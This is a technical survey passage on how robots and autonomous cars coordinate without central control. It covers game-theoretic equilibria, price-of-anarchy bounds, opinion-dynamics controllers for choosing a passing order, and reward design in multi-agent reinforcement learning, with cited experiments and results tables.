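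This took 89 milliseconds on average for three cars merging on a ramp and 860 milliseconds for four. The solver succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 merges with slightly different starting positions. The failures typically began with a guess in which one car drove through another, and the solver could not separate their paths. The solver is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, and different starting guesses can lead it to different equilibria.

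*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice between equilibria explicit. Its planner, GTNS, prepares a graph of one-second motions for each robot and searches through combinations of these motions. It drops a partial plan as soon as one robot could get to the same state in the same time at a lower cost. This test is weaker than the definition of an equilibrium because it ignores changes of plan that would take the robot somewhere else.

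Among the plans that pass the test, GTNS returns the one that minimises a global objective set by the user. At a four-way intersection, Engle and colleagues gave robot 1's cost a weight of $\alpha$ and robot 2's cost a weight of $1 - \alpha$. Robot 1 went first when $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, and otherwise robot 2 did. The weight therefore acts as a priority, and all the robots must use the same value.

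### What each robot must know about the others

An equilibrium depends on everyone's costs, so a robot that computes one needs to know the others' costs. Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume that a car has a good estimate of its neighbours' costs, perhaps from watching how they drive. They also tested a wrong estimate, with a simulated car that expected a pedestrian to walk faster than the pedestrian did and planned to cross just behind. The pedestrian walked straight on at constant speed and didn't react to anyone. The car replanned continuously, which ALGAMES can do more than 60 times a second, and it slowed down and moved aside although its estimate never improved.

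Frequent replanning can make up for an error like this because the car can see that the pedestrian is still in the way. It helps less when the unknown cost determines who should go first. Suppose B's time at the doorway is three times as valuable as A's, so B's cost is 3 for passing second and 6 if both wait, while a collision still costs 10. In the mixed equilibrium, A's probability of going must make B indifferent between going and waiting, so it depends on B's costs and rises from 2/11 to 6/13. B's probability depends on A's costs, which have not changed, so it stays at 2/11. A now goes first 38% of the time and B, the robot in a hurry, only 10%, even if both know all the costs exactly.

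*Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (2026) studies robots that each act on their own observations, which may differ. Finding an equilibrium among all possible strategies is intractable in that setting, so the method is limited to strategies in which a robot's control is a linear function of its estimates plus a constant.

In dense traffic, each car also has to work out which other cars it is playing against. In *Multi-Vehicle Control in Roundabouts using Decentralized Game-Theoretic Planning*, Jamgochian, Menda and Kochenderfer (2022) put simulated cars in the same game only if they could see each other, directly or through a chain of other cars. Each car predicted that any vehicle it could see, but that could not see it, would keep its speed. The researchers ran five 100-second simulations of a real roundabout for each of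 three methods. With a simple car-following rule, there were 55.8 collisions per 100 seconds, as traffic came to a standstill and new cars kept arriving. There were 4.8 with a single game among all the cars and 0.2 with separate local games.

The local games were faster to solve because the largest at any moment had 1.8 players on average, compared with 6.2 when everyone played together. They still took about 2 seconds, while the simulated cars made a decision every 0.1 seconds. More importantly, the program solved each game once and gave the resulting plan to every car in it. Each car's cost function was known to the others, and the cars could not choose different equilibria, so the low collision rate does not show how they would fare if each solved the game for itself.

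### Robots that choose different equilibria

Engle and colleagues tested what happens when robots choose different equilibria, using simulated model cars 70 cm long in driving and racing scenes, such as a merge across two lanes and an overtaking manoeuvre that uses the oncoming lane. In one version, each car followed a trajectory from a different equilibrium without observing the others. The cars collided in most of the cases tested.

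Blindly following a plan is brittle, so the researchers also let the robots replan. At every step, each robot observed where the others were, computed the equilibrium with the lowest cost for itself, and carried out the first motion of that plan. The robots still collided in almost all the scenarios. They avoided collisions only in simple ones, such as when cars started far apart on a track.

The experiment shows that replanning doesn't always fix a mismatch, but it doesn't measure the risk, because the researchers don't report how many runs they made or the exact share that ended in a collision. The design also favours collisions. Each robot always preferred the equilibrium that suited it best, which at the doorway means that both go. If each had preferred the equilibrium that suited the other, both would have waited. The motions in the planner's graph also last a second each, which leaves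 a robot few chances to correct itself.

Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatch may also explain road accidents in which one driver misjudges another's path or speed, though some of those drivers probably just misjudged a distance. They put such accidents at 13% or more of the US total.

A robot cannot avoid mismatch by fixing an equilibrium in advance. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* that robots with different designs may have fixed different equilibria, and two identical robots may both claim priority. Their strategy leaves the choice open until the robots meet.

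### Working out which equilibrium the other is playing

In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer the equilibrium from what the others do. They found two equilibria when two agents cross paths in the open, one for each passing order, and the agent that passes first has a slightly lower cost. With three agents they found eight. In two of these everyone moves around a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise, and in the other six the agents pass one after another, with one equilibrium for each possible order.

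The robot starts by solving the game from 50 random initial guesses, which gives it a collection of candidate equilibria. It then repeats the following steps every tenth of a second:

1. It uses each candidate to predict where everyone will be next.
2. It compares the predictions with where everyone actually is, and gives more weight to candidates that predicted well.
3. It merges candidates that have turned out to be the same equilibrium.
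4. It follows its own part of the candidate with the most weight.

In 100 simulations with three agents, all the agents had lower costs than when the robot stuck to a randomly chosen equilibrium. Updating one candidate took under 2 milliseconds. With five agents and 150 candidates, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for driving.

The simulated people in these tests were playing an equilibrium of the same game that the robot was solving, so the robot's model of them was nearly perfect. Bhatt and colleagues tried a similar approach with a real person. Their robot computed two equilibria, one with both passing on the right and one with both passing on the left. After two seconds the person's path fitted both about equally well. After four seconds it was closer to passing on the right, and the robot passed on the right too. In simulations, their method for finding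 several equilibria took up to 50% less time than starting a solver from random guesses.

Inferring an equilibrium works well if one side has already chosen it. Peters and colleagues assume that the people agree on an equilibrium among themselves and that the robot has to follow. If two robots both use this method at a doorway, neither has made a choice for the other to infer. Each waits for evidence, and if they start with the same candidate equilibria and see mirror-image scenes, the weights they give those candidates stay balanced. A small random difference could lead each robot to favor one order of passage, but the method does not ensure that both favor the same one.

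### Choosing by the side on which agents pass

Another way to deal with several equilibria is to sort the possible plans by which side the agents pass on. Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if one can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle, so passing someone on the left and passing them on the right are in different classes. A solver that improves a path by small steps normally stays in the class where it started, even if another class has a much better equilibrium.

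*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists the classes first. For each agent, the planner finds the shortest path in every class, treating the other agents as stationary. It then combines the agents' paths, which gave 270 combinations in an example with five agents. The planner scores each combination by path length, smoothness and crowding, keeps the best few, and solves a potential game for each, with constraints that hold the agents to their sides. A penalty discourages switching sides from one plan to the next.

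In simulations, three agents finished sooner and stayed further apart with this method than with a potential game that ignored sides or a version of ORCA for robots that cannot move sideways. In a physical test with two robots and a person who behaved irrationally, the robots switched to another equilibrium, while the ordinary potential game failed.

The method narrows the choice, and robots with the same data and scoring would usually rank the combinations alike. But in a perfectly symmetrical encounter, passing on the left and passing on the right have the same score, so the robots still need a convention for breaking ties. The 1.1 m doorway offers no choice of side.

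### The price of anarchy

If robots do agree on an equilibrium, it may still be a bad one for the group. The price of anarchy measures how bad. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_{\gamma \in \text{equilibria}} C(\gamma)}{\min_{\gamma} C(\gamma)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a set of trajectories, one per agent, and $C$ is the sum of all the agents' costs. A value of 1 means that selfishness does not raise the total cost. At the doorway, the price of anarchy is 1 for pure equilibria alone and 3.6 with the mixed one included.

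Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, proved an upper bound for driving. They treat it as a congestion game, in which agents choose among shared resources and a resource becomes more expensive as more agents use it. They build the game in four steps:

1. They divide the road into cells and time into short steps. Each cell at each time step is a resource, and a car uses the cells that it covers at that moment.
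2. To represent the cost of driving close together, they add copies of this grid on which each car covers a larger disc. In one example the discs have radii of 1.5, 3.5 and 6 m. Two cars whose centres are 5 m apart don't overlap on the first copy but do on the other two.
3. The cost of a cell is a polynomial in the number of cars using it, with no negative coefficients and a degree of at most $d$. A higher degree means that each additional car nearby matters more. The usual cost functions for driving correspond to $d = 1$.
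4. Each car also has a personal cost, for example for time and discomfort, that depends only on its own trajectory.

The proof starts from the fact that no car at an equilibrium can gain by switching to its trajectory from the best overall plan. Summing over all cars, the total cost at equilibrium is no greater than the sum of the costs the cars would have if each switched alone. A car that switches adds at most one to the number of cars in any cell, which limits that sum to $\lambda$ times the best total plus $\mu$ times the equilibrium total. The price of anarchy is therefore at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. For $d = 1$ without personal costs, $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, which gives 2.5. For $d = 2$ the bound is 9.6.

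Personal costs improve the bound, because a car does not impose them on anyone else. Let $\alpha^*$ be the largest number such that every car's personal cost is at least $\alpha^*$ times its proximity cost, in every equilibrium and every best overall plan. Zanardi and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most

$$\frac{(k+1)^{2d+1} - k^{d+1}(k+2)^d + \alpha^*\big((k+1)^{d+1} - k^{d+1}\big)}{(1+\alpha^*)\big((k+1)^{d+1} - k^{d+1}\big) - (k+2)^d + (k+1)^d}$$

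where $k$ is the positive solution $x$ of $(1+\alpha^*)\,x^{d+1} = (x+1)^d + \alpha^*$, rounded down to a whole number. For $d = 1$, $k$ is always 1, and the bound simplifies to

$$\frac{5 + 3\alpha^*}{2 + 3\alpha^*}$$

This is 2.5 if personal costs can be negligible, 1.6 if they are always at least as large as proximity costs, and about 1.1 if they are always at least ten times as large.

### Measured ratios

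The bound applies to cars that commit to a whole trajectory at the start. Real drivers respond to what they see, so Zanardi and colleagues also trained simulated cars to do so, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They estimated the best total cost by training one policy to control all the cars together. They found equilibria by training each car separately to reduce its own cost, repeated this several times, and took the worst result. The table gives the ratio between the two.

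| Cars | Intersection | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.27 |

All the ratios are below 1.5, but the researchers acknowledge that these probably underestimate the true price of anarchy, because a few training runs are unlikely to find the worst equilibrium. The joint policy may also have missed the best overall plan, which would make the measured ratios even lower than the true ones.

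The ratio can also be near 1 when the delay is large. Suppose each robot's cost at the doorway includes a 10-second trip that it would make anyway. The best total rises from 1 to 21, and the total in the mixed equilibrium rises from 3.6 to 23.6. The ratio falls from 3.6 to 1.1, although the robots waste as much time as before. The driving experiments also included a cost for every time step of the trip, which probably lowered their ratios too.

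### Why a good bound is not enough

Zanardi and colleagues argue that if the bound is good, self-interested cars need no global coordination, because any equilibrium they reach will be efficient enough. The argument covers only cars that reach an equilibrium together, because the price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best plan and leaves out all other outcomes.

At the doorway, both pure equilibria have the lowest possible total cost. If each agent follows the equilibrium in which it goes first, A and B collide, at a total cost of 20. If each follows the one in which the other goes first, both wait, as in the polite deadlock, at a total cost of 4. Neither outcome affects the price of anarchy, which stays at 1.

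In the experiments, different training runs produced different orders of crossing the intersection, which Zanardi and colleagues call "driving cultures". Each car had learned alongside the cars it was measured with, so it had adapted to their order. The measured ratios compare these cultures with the best plan, but they do not measure what happens when cars from different cultures meet. The collisions that Engle and colleagues observed are better evidence about that case.

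### When agents need to coordinate

If robots could coordinate at every moment, they could avoid both bad equilibria and mismatches, but communication often takes a lot of resources. In *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, Probine, Low and colleagues (2026) examine when coordination is worth those resources.

They begin with two robots standing at the same point on a line. The robots want to move apart but also to spend little effort. If they move to positions $x$ and $y$, their shared cost is

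$$0.5\,(x^2 + y^2) + e^{-((x-y)/1.5)^2}$$

If both robots stay put, the cost is 1. If one robot moves 0.1 by itself, the effort adds 0.005 to the cost and the extra distance removes only 0.0044, so neither has a reason to move first and staying put is an equilibrium. If both move 0.1 in opposite directions, the effort adds 0.01 but the extra distance removes 0.0176. The robots therefore get stuck at a cost of 1 even though they have the same objective and could lower the cost to 0.886 by moving apart together.

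Staying put is a saddle point of the cost, which rises if either robot moves alone but falls if both move apart at once. A planner can detect such points from the cost's second derivatives, which describe how it curves in each direction. When the robots plan over many time steps, the planner can limit this test to some of them. Coordinating then rules out every equilibrium that the robots could improve by changing their moves jointly during those steps.

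In an example with six time steps, the robots swapped places for no benefit in one of the equilibria. Coordinating on steps 4 and 5 was enough to rule this equilibrium out. With ten time steps there were more bad equilibria, and the best solution was to coordinate from step 3 to step 8.

These examples involve two robots that move along a line, have no constraints, and know their shared cost exactly. The analysis also assumes that coordinating robots settle on the same solution. In the example with one move, the robots do equally well whichever one goes left, so ruling out the standstill still leaves two solutions.

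## Decision dynamics that commit to a passing order

Two robots that have ruled out standing still must choose between two equally good ways to proceed. Decision dynamics let them choose while moving. Each robot keeps a number for how strongly it leans towards going or yielding, and updates it from what it sees the others do. The update rule amplifies small differences, so two robots that start almost undecided soon take opposite roles.

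### Opinions that move apart

In classical models of how groups form opinions, each agent repeatedly moves towards a weighted average of everyone's opinions. The pull gets stronger as the opinions get further apart, so the agents can only end up agreeing. These models don't suit a doorway, where one robot has to go and the other has to yield.

Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, proposed a model that allows lasting disagreement. An opinion is a number that is positive for one option, negative for the other and zero for an undecided agent. Resistance pulls it back towards zero, while a social term pushes it in a direction that depends on the other agents' opinions. Attention is the strength of the social term, which saturates, or levels off, however strong those opinions become.

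For two agents that should take opposite roles, a simple version is

$$\dot z_A = -d\,z_A + u \tanh\big(\kappa(z_A - z_B)\big), \qquad \dot z_B = -d\,z_B + u \tanh\big(\kappa(z_B - z_A)\big)$$

where $d$ is the resistance, $u$ the attention and $\kappa$ the strength of the coupling. The function tanh is close to $x$ for small $x$ and levels off at 1 and −1. Adding the two equations shows that the sum of the opinions always decays to zero, so the agents cannot both end up leaning towards "go". Subtracting them shows that a small difference changes at the rate $2\kappa u - d$. If attention is below $d/(2\kappa)$, the difference dies away and both agents return to neutral. Above that threshold, any difference grows until saturation stops it, with one opinion positive and the other equally negative.

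If the two opinions are exactly equal, they stay equal, as the impossibility proof for identical machines requires. With real robots, the dynamics amplify any slight difference until the robots reach a decision.

The threshold also lets a robot ignore others until it needs to react. In *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022), the robot stays on course while its attention to an approaching person is low. When attention passes the critical value, the neutral opinion becomes unstable and the robot quickly commits to passing on one side. Afterwards, its opinion and attention return to zero. In *Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades* (2021), each agent's attention rises with the strength of its own opinion. This creates a second threshold, on the size of the input, so weak signals leave a network of agents near neutral while stronger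 ones set off a cascade of decisions.

A designer still has to choose the coupling strengths. Hu, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, computed them from a game between the agents, based on what each agent stands to gain under each combination of intentions. They worked out when the resulting decisions are stable in the case of two agents with two options, and demonstrated the method on simulated cars at a toll station.

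### From an opinion to a speed

Sinhmar and colleagues use these dynamics to build a controller for any number of robots, which they call neuromorphic decision dynamics. Each robot sees only the others' positions and velocities, not their opinions, and responds by changing its speed along a fixed path.

The robot first predicts its conflicts with other robots. Where two paths cross at an angle $\alpha$, the robots could come closer than the safe distance $d^{\text{safe}}$ on the stretch of each path within $d^{\text{safe}}/\sin\alpha$ of the crossing point. With a safe distance of 0.7 m, the stretch extends 0.7 m to either side at a right angle and 1.4 m at 30 degrees. The robot calculates when each of the two robots would enter and leave its own stretch at current speeds. If those periods overlap, the two are in conflict.

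Robot $i$ then adds up its conflict evidence $E_i$ over its neighbours $j$:

$$E_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,W_{ij}\,G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \tanh\big(k_g(t_j - t_i)\big)$$

- The pressure $P_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, measures how serious the conflict is. It is high if the robots would come too close before either has left its stretch.
- The weight $W_{ij}$ divides the robot's response among its neighbours, and all its weights add up to 1. Urgent conflicts get more weight, as do those in which robot $i$ would arrive second.
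- $G_{ij}$ compares the times $t_i$ and $t_j$ at which the robots would enter. It is positive if robot $i$ would be first, and the constant $k_g$ sets how much a given time gap counts.

The evidence drives the decision $z_i$, and the decision raises the attention $u_i$:

$$\dot z_i = \frac{S(u_i E_i) - \rho_z z_i}{\tau_z}, \qquad \dot u_i = \frac{u_0 + \kappa_u z_i^2 - \rho_u u_i}{\tau_u}$$

Here $S$ is a saturating function, in this case tanh. The constants $\tau_z$ and $\tau_u$ set how quickly the two numbers respond, and $\rho_z$ and $\rho_u$ set how quickly they decay. Without any decision, attention settles at $u_0/\rho_u$. The term $\kappa_u z_i^2$ raises attention once a decision forms, which helps the robot stick to that decision but can delay its return to normal speed.

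The decision then sets the robot's speed, which is its normal speed multiplied by $1 + \kappa_V \tanh(\kappa_z z_i)$. The parameter $\kappa_V$ limits the fraction by which the robot can speed up or slow down, and $\kappa_z$ sets how strongly its speed responds to the decision.

The robots influence each other through their motion. If A speeds up a little, its predicted arrival moves earlier, which strengthens its evidence for going, so it speeds up more. B observes the same change and treats it as a reason to slow down.

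### The point at which indecision breaks

Suppose that two robots are due at a crossing at exactly the same time. All the evidence is zero, and so are both decisions. Whether this tie lasts depends on the sensitivity $\lambda$, which measures how strongly a small difference between the decisions feeds back, through the robots' speeds, into the evidence. Sinhmar and colleagues show that the tie becomes unstable when $\lambda$ exceeds

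$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho_z\,\rho_u}{S'(0)\,u_0}$$

where $S'(0)$, the slope of $S$ at zero, is 1 for tanh. Faster decay raises the threshold and more attention lowers it. For two robots, each with no other neighbour, the paper's general expression for the sensitivity reduces to $\lambda = 2\,P\,k_g\,t\,\kappa_V\kappa_z$, where $t$ is the time left before they enter the contested stretch.

For example, let the pressure be 0.5, $k_g$ 1 per second, $t$ 2 seconds, $\kappa_V$ 0.5 and $\kappa_z$ 1, which gives a sensitivity of 1. Let both decay constants be 1 and hold attention fixed at 2, so the threshold is 0.5. If $\tau_z$ is 0.2 seconds and the motors follow commands at once, a small difference between the two decisions grows at the rate

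$$\frac{-1 + 2 \times 1}{0.2} = 5 \text{ per second}$$

A difference of 0.01 reaches 0.5 after $\ln(50)/5$, or about 0.8 seconds. A's decision is then +0.25 and B's is −0.25, so A drives 12% faster than normal and B 12% slower. If nothing else changed, the decisions would level off near ±0.70 and the speeds at 30% above and below normal. With a pressure of only 0.2, the sensitivity would be 0.4 and the same difference would shrink at a rate of 1 per second, so both robots would carry on.

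In this example the robots spend 0.8 of their 2 remaining seconds deciding, and the feedback weakens as $t$ falls. The guarantee is stricter and requires the order to form while the robots cover only a small fraction of the distance to the contested stretch. If that fraction were a tenth, robots with a top speed of 1.5 m/s would have to detect each other 12 m before the stretch. The paper's practical starting rule is much looser, adding the stopping distance to the distance covered at top speed during the sensing delay and five response times. With a stopping distance of 0.5 m, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a response time of 0.2 seconds, this gives about 2.2 m.

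The robots stay safe even if they decide slowly, because a robot that would arrive second stays out of the contested stretch of its path until the other has cleared it, stopping if necessary. In a simulated encounter between six robots, all of them slowed down at first, and then their decisions diverged.

### More than two robots

With larger groups, $\lambda$ becomes the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how each robot's speed affects every other robot's evidence. The corresponding eigenvector gives the pattern of decisions and always has both positive and negative entries, so some robots speed up while others slow down. Each robot's relative speed then determines its place in the order. Because this ranking cannot be circular, the robots avoid the deadlock of the four cars that each waited for the car on the left.

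Sinhmar and colleagues illustrate this with three robots that are all in conflict. The decisions settle at about 0.38, −0.28 and −0.10 for robots 1, 2 and 3, so robot 1 goes first, then robot 3, then robot 2. Once robot 1 has cleared its conflict with robot 3, the values shift to 0.16, −0.23 and 0.07. Robot 3 switches from slowing down to speeding up and still passes before robot 2.

The weights also let robots divide the work of avoiding collisions without agreeing on shares. A robot with several urgent conflicts gives each of them less weight, while a neighbour with only one conflict puts nearly all its weight on that one. ORCA instead assigns each robot in a pair a fixed half of the work.

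### Simulations and six real robots

The researchers compared the controller with ORCA, LivePoint and two safety filters based on barrier functions, one centralised and one decentralised. They simulated agents that, like cars, could not move sideways, using 50 random layouts for each group size of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 32 agents. In all 250 runs with the new controller, every agent reached its goal and kept at least 0.7 m from the others. LivePoint did best among the other methods, but its success rate was below 100% and fell as the groups grew. ORCA and both filters did worse, and their average closest approach was under 0.7 m.

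Two crowded scenes, each with 15 agents, show the size of the gap. In one, the agents started around a circle and headed for roughly opposite points. In the other, groups of nearly parallel paths crossed. The table gives the number of pairs of agents, out of a possible 105, that came closer than 0.7 m to each other.

| Method | Circle | Crossing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic decision dynamics | 0 | 0 |
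| LivePoint | 6 | 15 |
| ORCA | 9 | 20 |
| Decentralised barrier-function filter | 16 | 41 |

The comparison favors the new controller. ORCA's guarantee assumes that agents can change velocity almost instantly, which a car cannot do, and the paths in the 250 layouts crossed at 70 degrees or more, far from the head-on case that the controller does not cover. I still take the result seriously because the other methods failed on safety, which ORCA and the filters are designed to provide. Waiting for a turn added time, and trips took longer as the groups grew.

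The researchers also tested six TurtleBot3 robots, which are small, wheeled and drove at about 0.2 m/s. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and the robots did not communicate with each other. In two runs where the robots crossed to opposite sides, each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 cm. The passing order changed from 2, 4, 6, 3, 1, 5 to 6, 3, 4, 1, 5, 2, so robot 2 went first in one run and last in the other.

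Nobody had assigned these orders in advance, which is what the researchers wanted to demonstrate. But a difference of a couple of centimetres determined whether robot 2 went first or last. The controller guarantees that some order will form, but has no way to put a robot with an urgent job near the front.

### What the guarantee requires

Sinhmar and colleagues prove that the robots never come too close and that every conflict clears in finite time, for any finite number of robots. The proof has several conditions:

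- Every robot cooperates and runs this controller.
- Each robot follows a smooth path that it does not change.
- Paths cross at an angle that is not close to zero, which excludes head-on meetings.
- Both robots in a conflict can sense each other, and each robot senses a limited number of neighbours.
- Speed changes alone can resolve the conflict, and whichever robot leads can keep moving.
- Some small difference exists between the robots, such as sensor noise or a delay.

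The last condition is barely restrictive in practice. Excluding head-on meetings is a much greater limitation, because two robots on the same line cannot get past each other by changing speed. Robots that face each other across the 1.1 m doorway are in this position. The controller then requests another route from the robot's path planner, so the decision about which robot backs off returns to the planner, which the theorem does not cover.

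### Keeping both outcomes open

The requirement that every agent run the same controller is also hard to meet on a public road. Qi and colleagues address encounters between two agents that may have different software. In their starting example, two robots in the middle of a room choose at the same moment between a charging bay on the left and one on the right, each with space for one robot. If each robot tosses a coin, they pick the same bay half the time. If both run the same deterministic program and see the same scene, they always pick the same bay.

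Qi and colleagues give each robot the full list of acceptable outcomes, here "A left, B right" and "A right, B left", without choosing one in advance. Each robot takes whichever bay the other is not taking.

Two robots that both follow this rule would each wait to see what the other does. Opinion dynamics break the wait. Each robot has an opinion, with positive values meaning left and negative values right, that evolves as

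$$\dot z_i = -3 z_i + 3\tanh\big(3(z_i - z_j)\big)$$

This is the earlier two-agent equation with resistance, attention and coupling all equal to 3. The attention threshold is $3/(2 \times 3) = 0.5$, so an attention of 3 is well above it. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, and after a set interval each robot drives to the bay that its opinion indicates. If B has already committed to going left, its opinion stays positive and makes A's negative.

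The paper proves that this works against any "rational" opponent, meaning one that always does its part in at least one acceptable outcome. The opponent may have fixed its choice, react to the robot or be an exact copy of it. The proof depends mainly on three conditions. First, for every role the opponent might take, the robot must have an action that fits everything the opponent could do in that role. Second, the roles must match in both directions, so if A answers "left" with "right", B must answer "right" with "left". Third, the opinions need enough time to settle before the robots act.

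Both agents must also share the list of acceptable outcomes and how it pairs their roles. Qi and colleagues compare this to the traffic conventions drivers learn. Sharing the list is a weaker requirement than sharing a priority rule, because it leaves open who goes first, but two companies would still have to agree on it.

### Three tests of the strategy

Without communication, a robot has to estimate the other's opinion from its motion. In the first test, a simulated car merging from a ramp checks whether the other car drives faster or slower than the middle of its speed range, then merges in front of a slow car or behind a fast one. Every merge was safe in 100 trials against cars with a random fixed speed and 100 against cars that used the same strategy with a random bias.

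The second test used two simulated robot arms on opposite sides of a table. Each had to carry two cubes to the other side, so they could block each other in the middle. Each arm had two opinions, one about reaching to the left or right and one about passing above or below. The arms finished the task in all 20 trials, but in only 3 with the coupling between the opinions switched off. With one arm as the permanent leader, they finished 11, partly because the follower kept waiting whenever the leader was held up.

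The third test returns to the problem of multiple equilibria. Two cars meet in a lane too narrow to pass, and one has to pull into a side pocket. The planner divides the scene into a three-by-three grid, then computes and keeps every equilibrium in which the cars make definite choices. There are usually one or two. The opinions then determine which one is used. The table gives the success rate over 100 runs for each pairing of strategies. A car with plan A or plan B always plays its part in one particular equilibrium, and under the priority rule the car closer to the conflict goes first.

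| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: plan A | Vehicle 2: plan B | Vehicle 2: priority rule | Vehicle 2: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Plan B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Priority rule | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The priority rule failed in about a quarter of the runs even when both cars used it. When the cars were almost equally close, noise and delay could lead them to different conclusions about which should go first. "First come, first served" has the same weakness. The opinion-guided car can briefly misread the other without harm, because its opinion keeps moving towards one of the two stable outcomes.

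An opinion-guided car can be made to yield every time, which the perfect scores in the table do not show. It adapts to whatever the other car has decided, so a car that always insists on going first will always do so. An opinion-guided car that shares a street with many such cars would keep pulling into the pocket, which is a form of starvation.

In a final run, ten vehicles drove through a map like a dense residential area and all reached their goals, each meeting at most one other vehicle at a time. That limit matters because the theory covers only two agents choosing between two options. With three agents and two roles, at least two agents must share a role, and the instability of the neutral state no longer guarantees a workable arrangement. Qi and colleagues' method can handle an agent that doesn't run their controller, but only one at a time, while Sinhmar and colleagues' method can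 handle groups of any size if every member runs theirs.

### Agreeing on an order in a corridor

*Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) covers a case between these two, with two to four simulated robots approaching a corridor from both ends. Each robot holds an opinion about every possible passing order, of which there are 2 for two robots, 6 for three and 24 for four. An order such as "2, 1, 3" already gives the robots different roles, so here the robots have to agree, and the coupling pulls their opinions together.

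Once a second, each robot does the following:

1. For every order, it compares how the others have just moved with the paths they would have taken under that order.
2. It raises its opinion of the orders that fit well and lowers its opinion of the rest.
3. It picks an order at random, with better-supported orders more likely, and follows its own part of the plan.

The random choice provides the initial difference, and the coupling then brings the robots to one passing order. Close to 100% of trials succeeded, with at least 40 trials of each layout. The success rate stayed that high when each robot tracked only some of the others, chosen for their closeness to it and to the corridor. When each robot treated all the others as stationary obstacles, every trial ended in deadlock.

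Unlike the controller of Sinhmar and colleagues, this method gives the designer some influence over who goes first. In a layout with three robots, every passing order occurred when the robots had no initial preference. When their initial opinions favoured whichever robot was nearer the corridor, the nearest robot went first in all 30 runs. In another layout, robot 1 had to wait for both others in 42% of runs. Giving every robot a bias towards the two orders that put robot 1 in the middle limited all runs to those two. This removed the unfair outcome, but someone had to decide beforehand that robot 1 should not go last and build that into all three robots.

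The robots also know one another's destinations and share the same precomputed maps of possible paths, which took two hours to prepare for four robots. With more than four, the space became so congested that robots could not get past each other even when they agreed on the order. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025) trains robots to choose cooperative ways of passing around one another, and tests them in simulation and on real robots. It similarly gives each robot the others' current states, and leaves estimating them from observation to future work.

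## Learned policies and how they compare with designed ones

People wrote the rules for all the controllers described so far. In reinforcement learning, a robot instead learns a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns its observations into an action. The policy acts almost at random at first, and a training program adjusts it over many simulated attempts so that it earns more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots learn in the same simulation. Nobody has to specify who yields at a doorway, but the robots may learn a convention that works only among themselves.

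### Observations, actions and rewards

The system in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* uses a common kind of policy. Its inputs are the robot's own velocity and heading, the velocity that would take it towards its next waypoint, and, for each neighbour, the velocity obstacle, the distance and a risk score. The risk score is $1/(t + 0.2)$, where $t$ is the number of seconds until a predicted collision, so a collision 4.5 seconds away scores 0.21 and one 0.3 seconds away scores 2. The policy outputs a small change in velocity.

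After each step, the robot receives a reward made up of four terms:

$$r = \alpha \cdot \text{progress} - \beta \cdot \text{unsafe velocity} - \gamma \cdot \text{urgency} - \eta \cdot \text{collision}$$

The first term, progress, is how much closer the robot has come to its goal. The second penalises velocities inside a velocity obstacle, the third penalises a short time to collision, and the last applies only if the robot hits something. The designer chooses the four weights.

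This reward has no separate term for delay. A robot that stands still at a safe distance from the others gets zero at every step, so waiting lowers its total reward only because training counts later rewards for a little less. That may be one reason robots with this policy tend to stop and wait for each other at a doorway.

Other designers penalise time directly. *PC2P* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that move on a grid and exchange messages with selected neighbours. An agent loses 0.075 points of reward for each time step it spends away from its goal and 0.5 for an attempted collision, and gains 3 for reaching the goal.

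The ratio between the penalties determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent can move into a gap now or wait one step, and moving now leads to a collision with probability $p$. If nothing else matters, moving is better when $0.5p < 0.075$, or when $p$ is below 15%. With a collision penalty of 5, the limit would be 1.5%, and two such agents could easily end up waiting for each other. With a penalty of 0.1, it would be 75%, and both would move into the gap.

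*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses this effect to produce a mixture of drivers. Each simulated car receives a reward of 0.25 per waypoint, and the waypoints are about 5 seconds apart. A collision subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $C$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the program draws separately for each car and gives to its policy as an input. At 5 m/s, a car with $C = 1$ loses 1.5, the reward for six waypoints. A car with $C = 0.1$ loses 0.15, less than the reward for one waypoint, so a crash that gets it to a waypoint sooner can increase its total reward.

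The training records show that the cars behaved accordingly. Pairs in which both cars had $C$ below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car had $C$ below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% expected by chance. Pairs with only one such car were still three to four times as likely to collide as pairs with none, so a careful driver could only partly make up for a reckless one.

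### Learning while the others learn

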